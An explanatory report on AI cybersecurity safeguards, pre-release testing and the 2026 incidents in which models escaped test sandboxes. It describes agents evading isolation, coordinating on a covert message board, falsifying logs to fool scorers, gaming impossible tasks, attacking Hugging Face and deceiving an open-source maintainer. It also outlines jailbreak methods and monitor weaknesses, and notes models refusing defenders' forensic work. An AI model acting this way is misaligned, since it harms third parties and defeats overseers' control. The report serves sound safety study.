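# Cybersecurity failures from under-tested AI safeguards, and proposals for stricter testing before release

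## What safeguards are and what pre-release testing checks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By 2026 the best of them could find flaws in software and write working code to exploit them, with little human help. The companies that build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model before release to learn what it can do and whether the protections around it work. In 2026 some of those protections failed, others were publicly disputed, and experts, companies and legislators began calling for stricter testing.

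To repair a flaw in a program, defenders must first find it, and they often have to show that an attacker could exploit it. Attackers need the same skills, which security specialists therefore call "dual use". The problem is most serious with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic claimed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It gave the general public Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards.

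Blocking the skill for everyone can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent (a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *An AI Security Facepalm*, a commentary by the analyst firm Forrester, reports that commercial frontier models refused when the defenders asked them to analyse the attacker's commands. Hugging Face used its own open-source models for the forensic work.

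### Two kinds of protection

Press reports often use "safeguards" for everything that keeps a model from causing harm. This covers two different things, and most of the events of 2026 are hard to follow without distinguishing between them.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, defines misuse safeguards in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical measures that stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. The most basic measure is to train the model to decline dangerous requests. Developers also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. In addition, developers monitor accounts for patterns of misuse and limit who gets access. Anthropic concedes that none of its layers is perfect alone and relies on the combination.

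A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, which is called a false positive. Misses sometimes happen because the user has found a jailbreak (or bypass), a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow answer, but developers most fear universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign but close to harmful ones, and calls this a safety margin. When the margin is wide, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that is probably harmless, but programmers debugging their own code run into more refusals. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

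Containment keeps a model under test from reaching systems outside the test. It consists of isolation, limits on network access, monitoring, and a way to stop the run. Testers call the isolated computing environment a sandbox, and ordinary users never encounter it.

Testers who want to measure the most a model can do have to remove its misuse safeguards, because refusals would hide its abilities. They then have to rely on containment to prevent harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion during an internal test of hacking ability. The company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the classifiers it uses in its products. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, the earliest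 in April. Those models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training.

The breaches disclosed in July 2026 were failures of containment. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) correctly included OpenAI's statement that it had intentionally reduced the safeguards, but a hurried reader could easily misread this as saying that the safeguards broke. The breaches are poor evidence on whether a released product's classifiers would stop a criminal. The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 was about misuse safeguards and involved no escape from a sandbox. Anthropic suspended the model after Amazon researchers reported a bypass and the US government imposed export controls.

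Misuse safeguards and test containment are not completely separate. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents, which implies that misuse safeguards can serve as backup containment during a test. OpenAI also concluded that it needs stronger cyber protections while evaluations run. But any protection that testers leave on may lower the model's score and make the measurement less accurate.

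### Three questions a test can answer

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In cybersecurity, the usual format is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide secret text on a target computer and the model passes if it retrieves the text. Success is stronger evidence than failure, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or some extra training. Britain's AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its testers have a long way to go before they could claim to match what a well-motivated attacker might get from a model. They therefore ask developers for a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training to refuse, as well as the public version. They also want to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on chosen tasks.

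What a model *tends* to do is a separate matter, and Anthropic's three incidents illustrate it better than most planned tests. In each case the company's prompt stated, wrongly, that the model had no internet access, and set it the task of capturing a flag. Three different models then met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, even though its written reasoning identified the target as a real system.
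- Mythos 5 produced reasoning that publishing its booby-trapped software on the real internet would be wrong, then reasoned its way back to the premise that everything was simulated, and published it.
- A newer internal research model stopped, though only after it had compromised a real company's application.

All three models could break into their target systems, mostly with basic techniques, so a capability score on those targets would not have distinguished them. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with progress from older models to newer ones, but warns against firm conclusions because the incidents cover six runs in three different scenarios and were not a controlled comparison.

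Tendency is also hard to measure because it shifts with circumstances. In November 2026 research reported by Business Standard, Anthropic argued that a single-prompt test can miss changes in a model's behavior over a conversation, such as refusing at first but complying after several follow-up questions. High refusal rates can mislead too, because a model that refuses every question about a sensitive subject scores well but may be useless to people with legitimate reasons to ask.

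A safeguard evaluation checks whether misuse safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. The main method is red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses before an adversary does. The test is informative only if it covers the protections that will be released with the system, which makes it nearly the opposite of a capability evaluation.

The answer to any one of these questions can be misleadingly alarming or comforting without the others. In 2024, American and British government testers evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American team got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks that were already public, and the British team could also defeat them routinely. But the model solved only 32.5%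 of the American team's 40 cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model, and 36% of the British team's "apprentice" level tasks, so someone who defeated its safeguards gained only limited help with hacking. The same safeguards would be a far more serious concern on a model with the skills Anthropic claims for Mythos 5.

Tests of Fable 5's classifiers measure what users can extract from the product, so strong results give no assurance about an agent running in a company's test environment with those classifiers off. A low capability score can also become outdated if someone connects the unchanged model to better tools.

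### From training to public release

Companies differ in the details, but the work runs roughly in this order.

1. **Set the thresholds.** Developers and government testers decide which capabilities would call for extra protection. UK AISI starts from particular routes to harm, such as help with an attack on critical infrastructure, and asks which skills the attacker would need. It writes its tests, scoring rules and the outline of its report before it receives the model, because there is little time afterwards.
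2. **Test during training.** The developer's own staff run automated tests while the model is still in development. Business Standard describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all building in-house systems for this, so that they can correct weaknesses before a final check.
3. **Measure capability in a sandbox.** Developers do this with misuse safeguards reduced or off, often with help from contractors. Anthropic's three incidents, for instance, arose in or around an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm.
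4. **Build the safeguards and attack them.** UK AISI recommends that the developer first state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, and plan regular retests. It wants third parties either to gather some of that evidence or to assess it.
5. **Give outsiders access.** Government institutes and independent evaluators run their own tests and report to the developer, ideally before release.
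6. **Weigh the findings and decide.** The developer rates what the tests turned up and chooses whether to release the model, to whom, and with which limits. One tool for this is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* offers a worked example for misuse safeguards.
7. **Keep testing after release.** New jailbreaks appear, and developers add features such as web search that change what a model can do.

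Outside testing can take longer than a launch schedule allows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described three tiers of testing, starting with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If these turn up something worrying, manual work takes another one to two weeks, and a full expert investigation can take several more. A model that triggers all three tiers therefore needs a month or more. AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" version, though nobody has settled how similar the proxy must be to the final model. AISI also considers the science of testing too young for independent testers to declare a system safe, even after a complete set of tests.

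The developer controls most of these steps. It trains the model, builds the safeguards, and usually decides how much access outsiders get and for how long. This arrangement stems from how the testing began.

### How pre-release testing began

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, voluntarily committed to the White House to carry out security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The risks they named included cybersecurity. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The Associated Press noted in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. CNAS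 (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that an accompanying White House document limited the commitments to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time.

Governments then set up their own testers. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Sunak said the public would no longer have to rely on companies "marking their own homework" (Bracknell News, *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*). The agreement was voluntary, but he acknowledged that binding requirements would probably become necessary. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

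An American AI Safety Institute followed in February 2024 within NIST, part of the Commerce Department. That August it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Its successor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first model on which the two institutes published results together. They ran separate but complementary tests and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model in October 2024. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, also did its own assessment. A second exercise, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December. Both institutes described the Claude findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Safeguards have probably become stronger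 since then. A later UK AISI report found signs of improvement, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

Well before the events of 2026, some of the people doing this work thought there was far too little of it. ITPro's *There needs to be an order of magnitude more effort* reported remarks by Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, at the 2025 RSA Conference, a security industry event. She said that some companies had built substantial evaluation teams while others had not yet staffed theirs, and that the field needed "an order of magnitude more effort". She was giving a judgement rather than a measurement, and she declined to name the companies lagging behind. Her institute also exists to do evaluations.

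John Flynn, the vice-president for security and privacy at Google DeepMind, described a gap in his own company's testing. His team ranks models by how well they resist attack, but found that these rankings did not always match the risks the models showed in real use. An artificial test environment may not resemble a real application, where the model can call tools and attackers can reach it indirectly. Daniel Rohrer of Nvidia argued for testing whole systems instead of models alone. He said a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, but the system a company builds around it may need only one, and the company can restrict it to that use.

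## Testing a model's hacking ability, and how tests reached real systems

A developer tests a model's hacking ability to find out how strong the released product's safeguards must be, so underestimating that ability is the worst error. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software vulnerabilities, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agent has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. OpenAI left its product classifiers off and let some agents reason for far longer than a customer's agent can. UK AISI's testers gave their agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

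Such tests rely on the sandbox to prevent harm, but a completely sealed one is awkward because agents often need to install software. As a compromise, OpenAI gave the agents no direct internet connection but let them all reach a package service, an internal server that downloaded software from the internet and passed it on.

Testers who want to measure a model's full ability have good reason to remove classifiers that block attacks, because blocking changes the score. They can still use monitors that read the agent's activity and alert staff, since these don't change the score unless someone stops the run. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It did not run them on the July tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

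### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The first warnings came from training runs. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an unintended message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI says an internal team noticed both the messages and the disallowed internet access around that time. The agents kept exchanging messages and accessing the internet in June.

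On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity continued for another week, until the load made the service unavailable late on 4 July.

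A new alert on 5 July led responders to the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the server. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders in June. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

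The agents were back on the internet by early on 8 July, and they built a new message board that day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected.

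OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face breach ended, that its own models were responsible. An alert on 19 July had led its staff to agents that by then had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had done most of the damage.

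The decision of 27 June looks like the clearest failure, because the responders already knew much of what the agents were doing and could have stopped the run without any new technology. But scanning a network is roughly what an agent is supposed to do in a hacking test, so an alert from such a test is easy to discount. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The restart is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had repaired the server but had not worked out why agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were cooperating.

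### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spend six days at its offices studying how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

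Most of the trouble began with impossible tasks. ExploitGym tells the agent to use one particular vulnerability, and the benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and the package service was one of the few systems they could reach.

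Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct secret text for any of their tasks. But they had also read the benchmark's published paper and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the text. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this scorer. OpenAI's technical account gives more weight to the agents' search for ready-made solutions. The difference matters for prevention because keeping answer keys off the internet would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

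The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A few declined, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning before withdrawing. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Testing these agents one at a time would probably have missed this behaviour, since the pressure came from other agents.

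The review has serious limits, most of which the reviewers acknowledge. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. The reviewers say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They could not query the internal model. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They caught errors in its work and expect that others remain. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, so the review is not evidence that the fixes work.

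### OpenAI's claims about its current protections

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from investigating this incident to make its monitors better at catching similar behaviour, so the claim is much weaker evidence of how they would handle something new. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with the claim, and staff who receive constant false alarms learn to ignore them. Most importantly, an alert does not stop anything by itself, and staff who had one two weeks before the breach let the run go on.

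A smaller worry is that monitors may read false records, because the agents developed ways to falsify the log of their own actions, hoping to fool the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small and obvious experiments, in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts. Either way, the agents showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought, so a monitor that read it would probably still have caught them.

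OpenAI also claims that its production set-up can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The set-up consists of the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before any task) and the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). The result comes from preliminary experiments with a test that OpenAI built after the incident. OpenAI's technical report attributes the figure to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, the company's coding product, in another.

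The ratio is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not state the starting rate with the claim. As a very crude illustration, a hundredfold cut in the 700 agents that joined the attack would leave seven, and only one was needed to start the message board. The real effect could be much better than that, because most agents joined after others had shown them what to do, or worse if the few that remained recruited the rest. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it tested. It had shut down the internal research model by 25 July and told the reviewers that its own researchers could not use it, so the figure may well describe different models.

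Even a solid 100-fold reduction would mostly be good news about OpenAI's products rather than its capability tests, which deliberately use a plainer set-up. Before using the production instructions in every test, OpenAI would have to show that they don't change the hacking score.

### Misconfigured tests at outside contractors

The OpenAI agents had to exploit previously unknown software flaws to get out, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that somebody had left open. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records and eventually reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search and had identified all three breaches by the second day.

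In the most damaging case, the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. Claude could not reach the simulated target, found the real company instead, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another case, the malicious software that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The newer research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it compromised one. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

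The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not a good estimate of how often a model would attack a real system if it had the chance. Most of those runs probably gave the model no particular reason to go outside the exercise, and few may have had a fault like this one. The review establishes that breaches went unnoticed for up to three months because nobody was watching the runs closely enough. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

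OpenAI had a very similar case at Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was involved in Anthropic's breaches. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the exercise at Irregular was supposed to be isolated but was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model exploited a real website whose domain had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

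Accounts of why the sandboxes had internet access differ. Both developers describe the access as a mistake, and Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about it. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites an unnamed source saying that the access was there for realism and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. On either account, a simple connection test before the run would have revealed the access.

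Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the environment, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Infocom identifies the model as Muse Spark. It also reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a sandbox based on UK AISI's testing framework and copied test answers from the code-hosting site GitHub. With so many developers affected, the problem is hard to blame on one careless company or one badly trained model.

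### UK AISI's tests on the open internet

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. To compare two simulated networks, its testers ran seven models on them 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, agents used the internet to act against real people and organisations, and the institute counted 19 such actions.

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are weaker evidence than they appear because the runs were not independent. AISI says most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and agents in later runs found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

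In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. Scientific American reports that the institute considers this its clearest example of an AI agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

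UK AISI is unsure how far the agent's reasoning treated all this as fiction. Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. The error does not fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had what they needed. The testers also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because they assumed that a model with safety training would not need that instruction.

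The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Staff then ended every run within an hour. AISI responded much better than OpenAI had in June, but still three days late, and until then safety depended partly on strangers' good judgement. AISI admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

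### What safer testing would require

In October 2026, scientists published an open letter on containing models that can carry out cyberattacks. Infocom counts 499 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field. The signatories attribute the breaches partly to unpredictable model behaviour and partly to a failure of basic security practice, and they want more work on both. The letter has no legal force. The signatories' requests overlap a good deal with the changes OpenAI announced in August, and together they suggest five rules for testing hacking ability.

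1. Disconnect the test from the internet unless someone can justify the connection. The letter asks organisations to begin from this default, and UK AISI has adopted something close to it. The rule has to cover indirect routes, since OpenAI's agents never had a direct one. OpenAI now bars high-risk work from both, apart from a restricted service for cached web content. Someone also has to check that the test really is disconnected, which Anthropic wrongly thought its tests were.

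2. Use layers of protection that don't fail together. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents chained several unknown flaws together and got out through one shared service. Its new design runs untrusted code in virtual machines and adds two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the larger cluster. It is also working towards having its own models attack these defences continuously, because a sandbox that was secure last month may not be secure after a software update.

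3. Watch the run while it is happening. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. UK AISI is introducing live monitoring that can block actions as well as flag them. Reading the transcripts afterwards is still useful, but by then the agent may have attacked someone.

4. Give the people on call the authority to stop a run, and make stopping the default. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts have to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

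5. Report failures to people outside the company. The letter proposes an international body that would set containment standards, receive reports of failures and later make them public. There is already some evidence that disclosure works, since Anthropic went looking for its own breaches only after OpenAI had announced one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, likewise asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports.

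Testers should also check that the tasks are possible. Unsolvable tasks caused much of the behaviour at OpenAI and contributed to it at UK AISI. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. These improvements take little effort and are worth making, but they should supplement containment because they depend on the model following instructions, and testers don't yet know whether it will.

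Some of the other measures slow development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Disconnecting a test from the internet can also make its results less accurate. Real attackers look things up, download tools and research their targets, so an agent that can do none of this may look less dangerous than it is. A developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak, exposing the public to the risk that the test had avoided.

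How much disconnecting a model from the internet lowers its score probably depends on the test. Finding a flaw in a given program shouldn't need the live internet if testers load the necessary software and documentation beforehand. Testing whether an agent can research a company or deceive a software maintainer requires something that behaves like the internet. A simulation might be good enough for some of these tests, but simulations take work to build, and a model may recognize that they aren't real. A few connected tests may still be justified, with a short list of permitted destinations and someone watching who can cut the connection. Running tens of thousands of agents that way by default is much harder to justify.

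## Attacking the safeguards to see whether they hold

Once a developer knows what a model can do, it has to find out whether the safeguards stop people from misusing that ability. Capability scores aren't enough to show this. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, reports results from models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

### How to run a safeguard evaluation

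The developer should begin by writing down what the safeguards must block and whom they must stop. "Harmful cyber help" is too vague to test because it could cover both explaining a known flaw, which is routine work for a defender, and writing a working attack on a hospital's network, which usually isn't. Specifying the attacker is just as important because a teenager with a free account and a criminal group with paid staff pose very different threats. If the developer doesn't do this before testing, it can dismiss any successful attacker as unrealistic.

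Testers then set a budget of time, skill and access to match that attacker. Someone typing into a chat window controls much less than a programmer using the model's API, the interface through which other software connects to it. The budget should also specify whether the company may ban the testers' accounts, because bans limit how many tries an attacker gets.

Next, testers attack each layer alone and then the whole system. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's trained refusals miss 10% of attacks and its classifier misses 5%. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. If the same disguise tends to fool both layers, the figure could be as high as 5%. The developer can find out which is closer only by testing the complete system. Testing the layers separately is still useful because it shows how much the system depends on each one. If it depends mostly on the classifier,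 very little prevents misuse by a customer who is exempt from it.

Replaying old attacks is the cheapest step. Testers collect every published jailbreak, including those for earlier and competing models, and run them on the new system. This can expose weaknesses even at a company with strong defences. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, Google DeepMind compared several methods of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks and found that known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against all of them.

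Testers also need new attacks, which can come from experts, automated tools and the public. Experts can adjust their attacks as they see how a system responds. The AI Security Institute's specialists found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, when they tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic. A separate exercise on agents with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities, although the two counts aren't comparable. Automated attacks can try far more variations than a person can, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced one that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Bounties pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Software companies have long had procedures for receiving such reports, and the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security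 Centre, explores how far those procedures can work for AI safeguards.

After a repair, testers have to run all the tests again. They should add variants of the attack that succeeded, since a patch that blocks only the original wording would pass if they just repeated that attack. They should also include harmless requests, to see whether the repair has added false positives.

Testers should record how many hours, prompts and banned accounts each attack took and how much money it cost, as well as whether it succeeded. Otherwise a jailbreak that took a novice ten minutes looks the same in the results as one that took a team of experts a week.

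### DeepSeek's old jailbreak

The clearest example of what a replay test can catch comes from FAR.AI, a Berkeley research nonprofit that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). They used DeepSeek's official API to send it dangerous requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request.

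They then tried three kinds of attack that need no expertise in machine learning.

| Kind of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for an earlier model | 100% | about 15 minutes | the user's prompt |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | the prompt and the system message |
| Interference with the model's reply | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | the prompt, the system message and part of the reply |

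Success rates ranged from 98% to 100% across the subject areas. The public jailbreak had circulated on social media for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek could have discovered this in minutes by trying the jailbreak before release, so either nobody there tried it or the company released the model despite the result.

Struppek and colleagues attribute these success rates to "low-skill attackers". FAR.AI's own researchers carried out the attacks, so this is an inference from how simple the attacks are. The inference is very convincing for the public jailbreak, which an attacker only has to copy, but weaker for the other two, which took specialists up to two and a half hours to develop and which a beginner might never think of.

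The researchers also checked whether the jailbroken model kept its abilities. Some jailbreaks impair a model so much that its answers become useless, and a tester who counts only refusals would miss this. The jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model because its developer mostly loses the ability to fix it afterwards. DeepSeek can publish a better version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

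### Why single prompts and refusal rates mislead

If DeepSeek had tested its model only with direct requests, it could truthfully have reported a refusal rate of 100%. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns about such results. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests, so the claim is only as reliable as those tests.

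Tests that use single prompts miss requests that turn harmful gradually. In Anthropic's example, a user seeks help with a romance scam through a series of innocent-sounding questions about helping a widowed relative find a partner with money. Business Standard reports that Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and that the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This rule is sensible, but a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, so developers shouldn't compare failure rates from conversations of different lengths.

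*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, compares single-prompt attacks on closed models (those that users can reach only through the developer's service) with attacks that continue over several turns. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 18.10% to 73.35% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and from 2–4% to 11–16% against Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-5.4 and Claude looked about equally safe on single prompts, but attacks over several turns succeeded clearly more often against GPT-5.4.

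There is some contrary evidence. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight models' refusals after one exchange with their refusals over a longer task, using requests from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. The two rates differed by only 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more often in the longer test, and the other four less often. The comparison is rough because the prompts and tools also differed between the two tests.

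These findings probably don't conflict. In AgentHarm, the extra turns come mostly from the agent using its tools, whereas in Cisco's tests they came from an attacker trying to get the model to comply. If that explains the difference, a long conversation isn't especially dangerous in itself, and a developer who lengthens a test without adding a persistent attacker will learn little.

Another problem with refusal rates is that someone has to decide what counts as a refusal. Developers increasingly leave this to another AI model, since people can't read hundreds of thousands of replies. Anthropic found that such judges can miss harmful information and favour longer answers and models from their own developer. A judge may pass a reply because it opens with a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Anthropic recommends checking the judges against human experts, reporting the statistical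 uncertainty and measuring refusals of harmless requests alongside compliance with harmful ones.

### Measuring effort in hours and dollars

The UK's AI Security Institute has the longest public record of how much work a universal jailbreak takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to break. The time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team. The team had still broken every system it tested.

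The 40-fold improvement the institute found is real, but it covers only certain categories of request on models with strong safeguards. Davies said in the talk that safeguards against biological misuse took five hours to break, while those against other harmful content took ten minutes, which suggests that developers focused on the outcomes they feared most. Davies also found that a model's general ability was a very poor predictor of its resistance to jailbreaks. Better safeguards came from engineering work, so developers can't expect their next model to be harder to break just because it is smarter.

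The latest figure for hacking, from May 2026, is about six hours, which is how long the institute's red team needed to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This can't be compared directly with the earlier seven hours, because the two figures come from different models and "hacking tips" may be less than a universal jailbreak. Six hours is still less than a working day, though a beginner would presumably need much longer than Davies' team, unless somebody with the team's skills published the result.

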